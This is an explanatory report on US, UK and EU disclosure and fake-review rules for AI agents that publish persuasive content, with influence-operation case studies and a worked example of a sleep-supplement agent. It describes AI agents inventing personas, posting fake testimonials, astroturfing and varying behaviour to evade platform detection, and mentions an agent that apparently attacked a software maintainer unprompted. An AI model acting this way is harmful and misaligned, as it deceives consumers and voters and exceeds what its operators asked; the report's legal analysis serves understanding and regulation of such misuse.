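# Disclosure and authenticity obligations for AI agents that publish persuasive content

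## What is an AI agent that publishes persuasive content, and what might it hide?

Disclosure obligations require whoever publishes persuasive material to tell readers something about its source, for example that an advertiser paid for it or that a machine wrote it. Authenticity obligations forbid faking the source, as a company does when it invents a satisfied customer. Lawmakers, consumer agencies and social media platforms wrote many of these rules when only people could publish. Software can now do most of a publisher's work, including opening accounts, writing first-person stories for them, and answering commenters, and it can carry on for weeks without anyone approving each post.

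In this field, an agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and can act, for example by posting, without a person approving each action. Most agents consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, connected to tools such as a web browser. The operator is the person or company that sets up the agent, gives it a goal and runs it. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The two are often the same, but some companies make a business of keeping them separate. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traces about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts on X to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The sites switched political sides depending on who was paying. Anthropic identified the operator but could not confirm who the customers were.

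A persona is an invented identity, with a name and a life story, that an account posts under. Making a convincing one used to take patience. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a Russian network built around a fake think tank, the International Burke Institute, whose supposed analysts did not exist but had AI-generated profile photos and appeared in videos talking to the camera. The network's Instagram accounts had about 200 followers. Researchers have also used personas, letting AI accounts with made-up biographies argue with the users of a Reddit debating forum.

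Persuasive narrative content argues by telling a story, usually a first-person account of having a problem, trying something and seeing what happened. Its force depends on the events having happened to somebody. For example, "I slept through the night for the first time in years" is worthless as evidence for magnesium if nobody had that experience, whereas the general claim that magnesium helps people sleep is true or false whoever writes it.

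Astroturfing means making one interested party's campaign look like the independent views of many people. Anthropic gives the example of a hundred accounts that seem to belong to ordinary citizens of a country and all push the same political view over a week.

A publishing agent is not inherently deceptive. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) accept that AI tools that disclose that they are AI and don't impersonate anyone might help people who lack the time or don't speak the language to join civic debates.

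### Bots, drafting tools and agents

A scheduled bot posts prewritten messages at preset times. It can run a thousand accounts, but it can't answer a question that nobody anticipated.

A person who posts AI-drafted text still decides what to publish, where and when. Anthropic found a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, a Russian state outlet, working this way, using Claude to turn local news, polling data and opposition posts into Russian-language articles.

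An agent with a standing goal decides for itself how to pursue it. Its operator might say only "raise sales" or "turn people against this bill". The agent looks at what is getting attention, picks a topic and an account, then writes and publishes the post. It then reads the replies, chooses which ones to answer, checks the results and adjusts its approach. A false sentence can reach thousands of readers without anyone reviewing it first.

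Real operations often combine features of bots and agents. One person in the Gaibandha District of Bangladesh ran a program called "fake_news_3.py", which had Claude produce fixed batches of 15 headlines, three fabricated stories and 15 image prompts. Claude wrote all the text but decided very little, so the case is closer to a bot than to an agent. An earlier operation, with more than 100 personas on Facebook and X, left somewhat more to the model. Its operators used Claude for decisions about timing as well as for writing, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic's Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. In mixed cases, the most useful question is probably whether a person or the model decided to send a particular reply to a particular reader.

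### Four facts a reader may be missing

Someone who comes across a persuasive post may lack four separate pieces of information:

1. A machine wrote the post.
2. The account acts for somebody, and the reader does not know whom.
3. Somebody is paying to advance a particular interest, which may have little to do with the apparent subject.
4. Many accounts that look independent have one source.

A reader can know any one of these without knowing the rest, although they are easy to conflate under the heading "AI disclosure".

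The startup Doublespeed, for example, manages at least hundreds of AI-generated social media accounts from a phone farm of more than 1,000 smartphones. In 2025 a hacker broke into its systems and exposed the products the accounts were promoting, often without the required advertising disclosure, according to a press report quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Advertising Company Hacked* (2025). A commenter on that post wrote that TikTok had since labelled the flagged accounts as AI-generated. A blog comment is weak evidence, but if it is right, viewers of those accounts could learn that the videos were AI-generated without learning that a client had paid for them.

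The reverse also happens, when real people hide that they are paid. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, identified dozens of TikTok and Instagram accounts on which young women praised a study app called Jenni AI. The women were real, but none of the videos that Indicator reviewed disclosed the payment, and more than a third of the profiles did not mention Jenni. An AI label would have been false and would not have revealed the payment.

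A company can also make one source look like many without automation. In what Indicator calls industrialized user-generated content, an app company recruits a handful to dozens of people, has them open new accounts, and pays them to post hundreds or thousands of videos that look spontaneous.

The paid interest can also be hidden behind an unrelated subject. 404 Media's *AI-Generated Pro-North Korean TikToks Are Also Bizarre Ads for Supplements* describes slideshows that told viewers the media had misled them about North Korea, then promoted an anti-ageing pill. A viewer wary of propaganda would have looked for a government behind the slideshows rather than a supplement seller.

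It was easier to tell whose interests LKM Company's news sites served than who the client was. The sites published 318 articles about the Democratic Republic of Congo, most of them favourable to its government. Anthropic suspects that a customer with a stake in the conflict between Congo and Rwanda was behind the work, but it found no evidence that any government directed it.

Companies that investigate covert influence campaigns define them by deception, not by machine authorship. Anthropic defines influence operations by their intent to deceive or covertly influence people, typically while concealing "origin, sponsorship, or coordination". OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) refers to attempts to sway opinion without revealing the "true identity or intentions" of the people responsible. Meta acts against coordinated inauthentic behavior, meaning networks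 of accounts that work together to mislead people with false identities, whatever the content. A rule that requires only an AI label would therefore disclose machine authorship, which is not part of any of these definitions.

### The sleep supplement

The owner of a small company that sells a sleep supplement might connect an agent to the shop's sales figures and tell it to raise sales. The agent could then set up 40 social media accounts for invented people, including a night-shift nurse and a widower. Each account tells how the person stopped sleeping, tried various remedies and recovered with the supplement. When a stranger asks in the comments whether the pills leave you groggy, the agent answers as the nurse and sometimes also posts as the widower to agree with her.

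The seller is both operator and principal. If the seller had hired a marketing agency to set up and run the agent, the agency would be the operator and the seller would still be the principal. The nurse and the widower are personas, and the 40 accounts together are astroturfing. Readers don't know any of the four facts, and telling them just one helps little. If every post is labeled "AI-generated", a reader may suppose that a real nurse used a chatbot to tidy up her writing. If the posts also carry a "paid partnership" notice, the reader learns that someone was paid but still thinks that a nurse tried the pills. Even if every profile names the seller, someone who sees three of the accounts may think they belong to three satisfied customers.

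An agent told only to "raise sales" might deceive readers by inventing people, even though its owner never asked it to. This is plausible because an agent has already published an attack on a volunteer software maintainer, apparently without being told to.

Most of what such an agent would need is already available. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* reports on a lawsuit over Rosabella, a supplement brand. A competitor, Humann, alleges that Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, directed and influenced the making of hundreds of TikTok videos and ads in which AI-generated "doctors" oversold its products. Humann also alleges that Ambrosia coached the video makers in a private chat channel and paid them commission on sales. Ambrosia responds that Humann has alleged no facts that plausibly show it induced the conduct. One of the video makers, Harry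 Chang, has explained his method on YouTube. He advises viewers to "make your avatar 50 years old" if the customer is 50. For one video, he copied a script from another account, generated the speakers and chose a synthetic voice, and the video drew 1.3 million views.

Invented life stories are also common in this trade. A report in the AI Incident Database describes an apparent network of TikTok accounts selling wellness products. On one account, the same influencer claimed several different pasts, including marriage to the highest-paid plastic surgeon in Korea. In the Rosabella case, people still picked the scripts and faces, whereas the sleep-supplement agent picks them itself.

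### AI swarms, and whether they exist

In a 2026 *Science* paper, Schroeder, Cha and their 20 co-authors address operations larger than 40 accounts. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents with five properties. The agents keep persistent identities and memory. They coordinate toward shared objectives while varying their tone and content. They adapt in real time to engagement, platform signals and people's replies. They need minimal human oversight, and they can operate across several platforms.

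Each of these properties removes a weakness of older networks, which relied on repetition, manual scheduling and rigid scripts. Investigators caught those networks largely because the accounts behaved too much alike to be independent. Agents that write differently from one another and post at irregular hours show less of this similarity. Memory lets a persona continue last week's conversation, and adaptation lets the operator test many versions of a message and spread the one that works.

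Schroeder, Cha and colleagues cite the Russian Internet Research Agency's human-run Twitter operation of 2016 as a contrast. One percent of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The authors say that swarms could do better, but they don't claim that swarms would, and they label the harms they foresee as conditional.

*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, October 2026) tightens the definition of a swarm so that researchers can test for one. The paper covers the risks for Africa and shares two authors with the earlier paper. Its definition requires multiple agents, coordination, persistence, adaptation and "collective agency", meaning that the system itself divides up tasks and revises tactics with less human direction than usual. Each of these is a matter of degree. The definition excludes a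 flood of AI-written political posts, a botnet that reposts central messages on a timetable, and a team of people who use AI to manage many accounts. The paper arranges the possibilities on a ladder, and the cases above fit on it roughly as follows.

| Level | What happens | A case that seems to fit |
|---|---|---|
| AI-assisted content production | People use models to write, translate or vary messages | The Sputnik Moldova editor |
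| Coordinated synthetic personas | Many accounts have distinct identities, but people largely direct them | The International Burke Institute's "analysts" |
| Adaptive multi-agent campaigning | Agents respond to engagement and change messages or targets with reduced supervision | The sleep-supplement agent, if it uses several agents |
| Goal-revising swarm | Agents also change their intermediate objectives and reassign tasks among themselves | None known |

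The authors call the top level speculative because fully autonomous swarms are "not yet proven to be widely deployed". They expect hybrid operations to come first, in which real influencers or activists choose AI-written material and post it under their own names. The components do exist. Small models on ordinary computers can already write short political messages in the voice of a given persona, but Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues point out that this does not establish what a complete campaign would cost.

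Meta took a similar view in August 2026. Every covert influence network its report describes used generative AI. One Israeli operation for hire used clusters of automated accounts to write relevant-sounding comments under its main accounts' posts, a tactic its operators called "Mother-Child". But Meta had not yet seen attackers use full agents, which plan and adapt by themselves, "extensively at scale".

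According to The Jerusalem Post (2026), however, a *New York Times* investigation the following month reported that groups in Iran, China and Israel had deployed hundreds of agents, which opened their own accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok and filled them with false posts about politics. The agents ran on Chinese models that anyone can download and modify. US officials called it one of the first times that agents using such models had handled every stage of a campaign.

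One of the groups was IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company that ran about 1,000 accounts posting both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu. Its co-founder Maor Sellek denies that this was an influence campaign and calls it defensive research. He says the company bought 10,000 accounts and gave agents control of them, but that only about a tenth were operational and the agents' comments did little to boost engagement.

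These reports conflict less than they appear to. The campaigns in the *Times* investigation used many agents on several platforms with little supervision. The published accounts don't describe lasting memory or adaptation to readers' replies, and much of the story relies on anonymous officials. People with knowledge of the campaigns also called them crude, according to the *Times* text reprinted as *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026). So agents that run fake accounts from start to finish very probably exist, but there is still no public proof of a swarm in the strict sense.

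Running many fake accounts does not by itself bring an audience. Anthropic shut down an account used to build a platform for manipulating Malaysian politics. The platform managed about 1,000 fake X accounts and gave each a warm-up period so that it would look real. Anthropic found no sign that the platform's material had spread into genuine communities, and most of the content it found across its influence cases drew little or no authentic engagement.

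All of this evidence has the same gap, because platforms and AI companies can report only the networks they catch. A swarm that varied its style and timing well enough would be the least likely to appear in their reports. Anthropic can watch a campaign being built on Claude but cannot follow it once it goes live. An operator can also run a downloaded model on their own machines, where no AI company is monitoring it.

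## What do endorsement and fake-review rules require of an agent's operator?

Consumer-protection law applies to an agent's operator whether or not an AI company monitors the agent. In the United States, the main enforcer is the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Section 5 of the FTC Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, and two documents apply that prohibition to recommendations from real or invented customers. The Endorsement Guides, last revised in 2023, explain how the FTC interprets Section 5. The Consumer Review Rule, in effect since October 2024, has the force of law, and courts can fine businesses that knowingly break it. Neither has a section on AI agents, but together they cover most of what a product-selling agent might do because they depend on what readers are likely to believe about a post.

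### The Endorsement Guides

The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement as a promotional message that consumers are likely to take as the opinion, finding or experience of someone other than the advertiser. The message doesn't need words, so a video of a famous golfer practicing can endorse the golf balls. A company spokesperson who praises a pain remedy on the company's behalf is not making an endorsement, and neither are two shoppers discussing detergent in an obviously fictional commercial, because viewers know that they are hearing from the advertiser.

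The 2023 revision added that the endorser "could be or appear to be" an individual, group or institution. One commenter on the draft called this ambiguous and asked the FTC to name virtual influencers (computer-generated characters used in social media marketing) if it meant only those. The FTC (2023) replied that the wording also covers writers of fake reviews, as well as non-existent entities that purport to give endorsements. The fictional night-shift nurse who recommends the sleep supplement is therefore an endorser.

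An endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion or experience. It must not make a claim that would be deceptive if the advertiser made it directly, so a seller can't use a customer's endorsement to make an unproven health claim. If the ad presents the endorser as a user of the product, the endorser must have been using it at the time, which rules out invented people.

Advertisers and endorsers must also disclose any unexpected material connection, meaning a payment, job or other tie that would affect how much weight readers give the endorsement. The disclosure has to be "clear and conspicuous", meaning hard to miss and easy for ordinary consumers to understand. On social media it has to be unavoidable, so a notice that appears only on a profile page or behind a link labeled "more" isn't enough. Even a platform's own disclosure tool can be inadequate, for example if it shows small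 white text on a pale background for five seconds. Nothing else in the post may contradict the disclosure. If an ad targets a particular group, the FTC judges the disclosure from that group's point of view and in the language of the ad. An agent that writes a different version for each audience would have to meet these requirements in every version.

More than one party can be liable for the same post. Advertisers are responsible for deceptive endorsements and undisclosed connections, sometimes even when the endorser is not. The FTC expects them to instruct their endorsers, monitor them and correct violations, and it rejected comments that called monitoring unreasonable. Endorsers can be liable for claims they know or should know are deceptive, as can intermediaries such as advertising agencies, public relations firms and review brokers that help create or spread such claims. When an AI agent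 acts as the endorser, no person fills that role, so the remaining parties are the principal, as advertiser, and any hired operator, as intermediary.

The Guides carry no penalties of their own. The FTC describes them as "not regulations", and to act against a company that ignores them, it must show that the conduct itself violated Section 5. Recovering money that way is slow because a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, closed a faster route. The FTC must now win a cease-and-desist order in an administrative proceeding, wait out any appeal, and then prove in a separate court case that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The FTC (2024) gave this slow process as a main reason for issuing the Consumer Review Rule, which lets it go straight to court.

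### The Consumer Review Rule

The Rule prohibits businesses from writing, creating or selling reviews or testimonials that materially misrepresent whether the reviewer exists, whether they used the product, or what their experience with it was. This prohibition also covers AI-generated reviews.

The FTC's first draft of the Rule prohibited any review or testimonial by someone who "does not exist". Trade associations objected that this would outlaw satire, and the FTC realized the draft might also outlaw virtual influencers, which the agency had not intended. The final version bans misrepresentation instead. FTC staff have since applied the same reasoning to ready-made AI avatars such as TikTok's Symphony Avatars. A company may use one in its marketing, but not to deliver a fake testimonial. The Rule does not require the company to disclose that the avatar is artificial, although a New York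 law on synthetic performers does.

Under the Rule, a review is an evaluation on a site, or part of a site, dedicated to reviews, such as a shop's product page. A testimonial is an advertising message that consumers are likely to take as a customer's experience, wherever it appears. A Reddit comment praising a pill is not a review. The Rule does not apply to the comment if an ordinary customer wrote it unprompted, but it may be a testimonial if the seller paid for it. Posts by a seller's own agent would very probably be testimonials, since they exist only to advertise.

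Another provision covers fake indicators of social media influence, such as followers, likes, shares and comments that come from bots or from accounts with no real person behind them. Nobody may sell these for commercial deception, or "purchase or procure" them to exaggerate their own importance for a commercial purpose, if they knew or should have known the indicators were fake. The FTC declined to limit "procure" to exchanges, saying it simply means to obtain. A seller whose agent creates fake followers for it therefore probably can't avoid liability on the grounds that it paid nobody for them.

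What a business must know to be liable depends on what it did. If it wrote, created or sold the fake, the Rule does not require knowledge. If it bought reviews from others or spread testimonials about its own products, it is liable only if it knew or should have known they were false. Warning signs include reviews that arrive too soon after purchase or describe the wrong product. A business that supplies the text of a testimonial also needs a reasonable basis for thinking the text is true of the person delivering it. The FTC cites its case against Google, which it accused of giving radio presenters a script about a phone while refusing to send them the phone. An operator whose agent writes personal stories for real influencers to read out would run the same risk.

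To obtain civil penalties, the FTC must show that the business actually knew its conduct was deceptive and prohibited by the Rule, or that the circumstances fairly implied such knowledge. It does not need to show this to recover consumers' losses.

The maximum penalty was $53,088 per violation at the end of 2025. Courts decide how to count violations and can impose much less. If a court counted one testimonial from each of the supplement seller's 40 accounts as a separate violation, the maximum would be about $2.1 million.

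The Rule has large gaps. It gives consumers and competitors no right to sue, and it exempts sites that only host reviews, so a shop does not have to check whether a reviewer is real. Its only disclosure requirements concern company insiders, such as managers who review their company's products. The young women who praised Jenni AI without saying they were paid would instead fall under Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides.

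### Enforcement since 2024

The FTC warned ten companies about possible violations in December 2025 but did not name them, according to FoodNavigator-USA's *FTC warns about 'fake reviews' in letters that could portend enforcement push* (2026). In the template for the letters, the FTC's *Warning Letter* (2025), staff wrote that they had reason to believe the recipient was breaking the Rule or had broken it, and told the recipient to stop immediately and describe its plans for complying within five business days. The template's sample accusation involved rewarding employees for collecting five-star reviews from friends and family, a practice that does not require AI.

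A case much closer to the sleep-supplement agent followed in April 2026. Vanilla Chip, which trades as TruHeight, sells supplements that supposedly make children taller. According to the FTC's *Complaint*, it acquired about 176 Facebook and Instagram bot profiles that posed as real users. From May 2023, a contractor ran the profiles, using ChatGPT to write comments on TruHeight's pages and replies to visitors. Some comments purported to describe customers' experiences. Co-founder Eden Stelmach told the contractor to use different internet addresses and virtual private networks, which disguise a user's location, to avoid detection by Facebook.

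The disguise only partly worked. In October 2023 Stelmach complained that almost 50 bots had been suspended in a week and that people were flagging them as fake. The contractor replied that 97 accounts still worked, about what it had expected, and that only 15% of comments were being flagged.

The FTC charged the bot comments under Section 5 and based its fake-review charge under the Rule on employee-written reviews on TruHeight's website. It probably didn't apply the Rule to the bot comments because the bot activity described in the complaint dates from 2023, before the Rule took effect. The case therefore supports treating chatbot-written comments from fake customers as deceptive, but it doesn't establish how the Rule would apply to them. It also ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations.

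The final order in July 2026 imposed a $4 million judgment. The FTC agreed to suspend the rest once TruHeight and its two founders paid $750,000, because they could not afford the full amount. TruHeight had taken in millions of dollars since 2020. The case also covered unproven health claims and paid-for reviews, so the payment doesn't show what fake accounts alone would cost a seller. *Concurring Statement of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson and Meador, 2026), by the only two commissioners voting on the case, mainly addresses those claims and reviews and mentions the fake profiles just once, in a footnote. The FTC did not charge the contractor.

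In May 2026 the Justice Department and Illinois sued Premium Home Service, which allegedly invented local home-repair businesses and praised them in fake reviews. The department alleges that the company took the reviewers' photos from unrelated organizations' staff directories. The suit seeks civil penalties under the Rule, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy.

### Rytr and the makers of tools

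In both cases the government pursued the business that the fake reviews promoted. The FTC had also tried to restrict a company that made a tool for writing such reviews, but later reversed itself.

Rytr sells an AI writing service that could generate customer reviews. In September 2024 the FTC published a complaint accusing it of giving its customers the means to deceive consumers. The FTC also alleged that offering a tool that could produce large numbers of reviews without regard for accuracy was unfair. Rytr settled, and in December 2024 a final order barred it from offering any service dedicated to, or advertised as, generating reviews or testimonials. Commissioners Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented.

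Ferguson later became FTC chairman. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told the agency to review past orders and seek to change any that unduly burdened AI innovation. That December the FTC set aside the Rytr order with the company's consent, arguing in its *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* that the original complaint had not described a violation.

The argument turned on "means and instrumentalities", the doctrine that someone who supplies the means of deception can be liable along with the deceiver. The FTC listed three situations in which it and the courts have accepted such claims, and explained why Rytr fitted none of them:

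1. **A supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use on consumers.** The complaint alleged only that Rytr's customers might create such material, and did not identify a single false review that anyone had actually used.
2. **The product or service is inherently deceptive.** Rytr's had an honest use, because it could draft a review for a real customer to edit.
3. **The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to break the law.** Some users had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews, but the complaint did not allege that Rytr knew of any illegal use, or even that anyone had published the reviews.

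The FTC also rejected the unfairness claim, because the complaint had not shown that the tool was likely to cause consumers substantial harm or that this harm would outweigh its benefits. It repeated a point from Ferguson's dissent that, under the same theory, the makers of pencils, printers and smartphones would also be breaking the law.

That comparison is reasonable for a tool that only produces a draft, but less convincing for an agent that invents the customer, picks the audience and publishes the story. The FTC also wrote that there were "at least" three situations, so there could be others.

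The legal risk for a firm that sells persona-running agents depends on what it supplies. A general-purpose agent that can post on social media has many honest uses, so its maker is probably as safe as Rytr. A firm that sells ready-made personas with stories of recovery is at much greater risk because it supplies deceptive marketing material, and it may also directly violate the Consumer Review Rule by creating or selling false testimonials. If its service has no real use except passing invented people off as customers, the FTC could call it inherently deceptive. The firm might reply that clients can use the service for openly fictional characters, but that would be hard to believe if it also advertised ways to hide the accounts from platforms.

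A firm that hosts agents on its own servers probably faces its biggest legal risk from what it knows about their posts. The complaint against Rytr never established where the text went. A hosted agent publishes the text itself, so the firm's logs could contain posts in which invented customers recommend a client's product to real people. A company that manages its clients' accounts, as Doublespeed does, also looks more like an advertising agency than a seller of writing tools. But the TruHeight contractor knew what its bots were for, and the FTC took no action against it. A developer who releases a model for anyone to download, and never learns what users do with it, faces even less legal risk.

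### Applying the rules to the sleep supplement

Suppose the supplement seller's agent starts every post with "#ad". FTC staff accept that this can adequately disclose a tie to the company at the beginning of a text-only post. But like a "paid partnership" notice, it doesn't correct the invented nurse's story, and the Rule has no exception for false testimonials labeled as advertising.

Under the staff guidance, a business also can't pay for five-star reviews, even if the reviewers disclose the payment. A review site that expressly claims to be independent can't fix that claim by adding that a seller owns it.

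A notice saying "this person is fictional" would come closer to complying. If it were so prominent that nobody took the story for a real experience, the post would no longer be a testimonial, but it would also lose most of its value to the seller. A faint notice under a convincing first-person story would fail because the story contradicts it.

The seller can lawfully have an avatar retell a real customer's experience accurately, but the avatar must not misrepresent anything important about the customer. If the customer was a retired man who slept badly now and then, a video of an exhausted nurse could mislead viewers about whom the pills had helped. Any health claim would still need scientific evidence.

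The agent might try other tactics, and the two sets of rules treat them differently:

| What the agent does | Section 5 and the Endorsement Guides | Consumer Review Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Posts as an invented nurse who recovered | Deceptive endorsement | Banned |
| Pays a real user for an honest post and hides the payment | Undisclosed material connection | Not covered, unless the user is an insider |
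| Has its personas follow and like the seller's account | Deceptive if it exaggerates the seller's influence for a commercial purpose | Probably banned |
| Invents a customer who was harmed by a rival's pills | Not an endorsement, but can be deceptive | Banned as a review; less clear in an ordinary post |
| Ranks sleep aids on a site that falsely claims to be independent | Deceptive | Banned |
| Uses an obviously fictional mascot | No endorsement | Allowed |

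These rules don't require the seller to disclose that a machine wrote the posts. They also have no general requirement to disclose that one operator runs 40 accounts, but the ban on invented customers makes such a network hard to run legally.

An agent with nothing to sell falls outside both sets of rules. The FTC acknowledged in its 2023 notice that its jurisdiction covers only commercial speech and does not extend to someone who acquires fake followers out of vanity. If the same nurse told voters that a proposed law would close her hospital, her story would be just as false, but it would not be a product endorsement or testimonial.

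The boundary is less clear when a company has a financial interest in a political issue. The Guides define "product" to include a company or a whole industry, so fake testimonials praising the supplement industry might count as endorsements. Fake opposition to a bill regulating supplements probably would not, even if the same company paid for both.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

British law is stricter in several ways. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 bans businesses from submitting or commissioning fake reviews, meaning reviews that are presented as a person's genuine experience but are not. It applies the same ban to reviews that conceal an incentive, whereas the American rules cover invented customers and hidden payments separately. Businesses that publish reviews must also take reasonable steps to prevent and remove fake ones, so hosts have no general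 exemption.

The Act also prohibits offering traders a service that facilitates fake reviews. A British regulator would therefore have an easier case against a vendor of agents that run personas than the FTC would after Rytr, at least where the agents write reviews. Since April 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their global turnover without going to court.

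The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids traders to submit or commission false consumer reviews or endorsements to promote products. It also forbids them to pose as consumers. This second ban is particularly relevant to agents because it covers the nurse whether or not her posts count as reviews. National authorities enforce the directive, and for widespread cross-border violations the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the trader's annual turnover in the countries affected.

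The British and EU rules also apply only to commercial practices, so the nurse could campaign against a hospital bill without breaking either. Neither set of rules contains a general duty to disclose that a machine wrote a post. In the EU, the AI Act imposes obligations of that kind.

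## What must an agent disclose under the European Union's AI Act?

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its transparency rules are in Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026. Unlike with consumer law, whether Article 50 applies depends mainly on what the AI system does, so it can also cover the invented nurse's campaign against a hospital bill.

Three of its duties matter for publishing agents:

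- **Article 50(1):** Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI.
- **Article 50(2):** Providers must mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect.
- **Article 50(4):** Deployers must visibly label deep fakes, and also AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

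The article is short, and most of the detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July. On that day the Commission approved only the content of the guidelines. It planned to adopt them formally once every language version was ready, according to the covering communication (European Commission, 2026). It has very probably adopted them since. The download page, the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers 23 language versions. But it gives no adoption date and lacks a Romanian version.

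Adopting the guidelines changes little in practice because, under paragraph 5, they are non-binding and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) still expects national authorities to use the guidelines as their main reference.

### Providers, deployers and clients

A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority for anything other than purely personal, non-professional purposes. If the supplement seller subscribes to a ready-made marketing agent, the vendor is the provider and the seller is the deployer. If she builds the agent herself, she is probably both, because in paragraph 11 the Commission treats an organization that develops a chatbot in-house for its own use as a provider. A court would probably be reluctant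 to let her avoid a transparency rule by arguing that an agent hidden behind 40 personas isn't in service "under her own name", though the guidelines don't address that argument.

Article 50 applies to AI systems, not to the models inside them. Under paragraphs 23 and 24, someone who releases only a model has no duties under the article, while someone who releases a complete open-source agent has the same duties as any other provider. The groups in Iran, China and Israel that reportedly ran agents on downloadable Chinese models, rather than the models' makers, would therefore have to comply for any output aimed at EU readers.

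Under paragraph 14, a company that commissions an advertisement from an agency, without controlling whether or how the agency uses AI, is not a deployer, so the labeling duty falls on the agency alone. American law is stricter on this point, since the FTC holds advertisers responsible for deceptive endorsements made on their behalf.

The Act covers providers outside the EU if people in the EU use their systems' output, unless the providers could not have foreseen that use. It covers deployers outside the EU if they foresee their content spreading to the EU, for instance because they post it on the open internet.

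### When the agent talks to someone

Article 50(1) applies only to direct interaction, which the Commission describes in paragraph 30 as a two-way exchange with a "genuine conversational or responsive character". One question and one answer are enough, and the AI can start the exchange.

The exchange is indirect only if a person properly reviews the text and sends it as the reader's main interlocutor. For example, a customer-service worker who drafts an answer with a chatbot, checks it and sends it does not trigger the duty. The duty still applies if somebody could have stepped in but did not.

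Paragraph 31 covers agents, and the examples after it include "AI bots on social networks and media". The law firm William Fry points out that the Act itself never mentions agents. A provider often can't know in advance whether its agent will meet a person, so the Commission wants the provider to build and instruct the agent to disclose that it is an AI wherever contact is reasonably likely. William Fry reads this as extending the duty from cases where contact is certain to cases where it is plausible.

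The same paragraph requires agents to disclose "both their artificial nature and the person on whose behalf they are acting", which would damage a covert campaign more than any other requirement there. If the sleep-supplement agent complied, the nurse answering the question about grogginess and the widower agreeing with her would each be identified as an AI agent acting for the supplement company. Anyone who read both replies would see that they had the same source.

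This requirement may not survive a legal challenge. Article 50(1) requires only that people learn they are interacting with an AI system, and the Commission's description of the notice in paragraph 35 mentions only the system's artificial nature. Alan Chan of GovAI, a non-profit that researches AI governance, had already concluded in *Labeling of AI Agent Activity in Article 50* (2025) that the article did not require telling readers whose system they were dealing with. A provider fined because its agent left out a client's name could argue that the Commission had invented the duty. The guidelines also don't say whom an agent should name when a marketing agency runs it for a seller, though naming only the agency would tell readers little.

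Providers can choose the form of the notice. The Commission suggests a greeting in which the chatbot says it is AI, or an AI label at the top of an email. In paragraph 38 it lists forms that are insufficient on their own:

- a statement in the terms and conditions, in a web address or in documentation
- a watermark or metadata that the person can't see
- an ambiguous word such as "assistant", or a human-like representation that could mislead
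- a general notice such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs"

The guidelines don't discuss a notice placed only in a social media profile. It would probably fail too, since paragraph 142 requires the information to be hard to miss, and many people read a reply without opening the author's profile.

One prominent notice before the first exchange is usually enough, but under paragraph 40, agents that give health advice will probably need to repeat it. An agent must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks what it is, or when the conversation suggests that the person is confused about this. For example, if a reader asks the nurse persona which hospital she works at, the agent must explain that she is an AI.

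Providers don't need a notice if it is obvious that the other party is AI. The Commission interprets this exception very narrowly in paragraphs 42 to 45. An average member of the likely audience must have "almost no doubt left", and it isn't enough that people in general know chatbots exist. A coding assistant available only to professional developers and a computer-controlled character in a single-player video game both qualify. A human profile picture or an audience that includes children or elderly people counts against the exception. An account designed to look like a nurse on a public platform would not qualify.

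Article 50(1) binds only providers, which is its weak point. If the seller buys an agent that discloses itself and then instructs it to pass as human, she breaks no duty under this provision unless her changes make her the provider of a new system. The vendor is supposed to ensure that people stay informed no matter who uses the product, so it would have trouble defending a notice that a customer can switch off with one instruction. But the guidelines don't say how well the design must resist such instructions.

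### Marking posts, and leaving clicks unmarked

Article 50(2) requires providers to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. Providers can use watermarks, which are hidden patterns in the content, or signed metadata, which is a verifiable record of origin attached to it. They must also provide a way to detect the marks, because a mark that nobody can check does not comply. The duty covers text that mixes human and AI writing, as well as rewrites that change a text's style, structure and meaning, but not grammar correction or translation.

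The Commission says in paragraph 63 that if an agent's action produces text, images, audio or video that people can perceive, the provider must mark it. The provider does not have to mark the agent's internal reasoning, or web requests and browser actions that people are not meant to perceive directly. Paragraph 68 also exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions.

Chan had argued for the opposite treatment of web requests and browser actions eight months earlier, while the EU was still preparing its detailed guidance. He worried that people mistake synthetic likes and shares for genuine opinion, which can affect what they believe is popular or acceptable. He cites the 2021 surge in GameStop's stock price as a case of perceived popularity influencing behavior.

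He first argues from the Act's wording that Article 50(2) covers an agent's actions. The article tells providers of systems that generate synthetic content to mark "the outputs of the AI system". The Act's definition of an AI system gives "decisions that can influence physical or virtual environments" as an example of outputs, and a click is such a decision. The list of examples is open-ended, so an output could be anything that a system infers how to generate from its input. Software also often represents an agent's actions as text, which the article covers explicitly.

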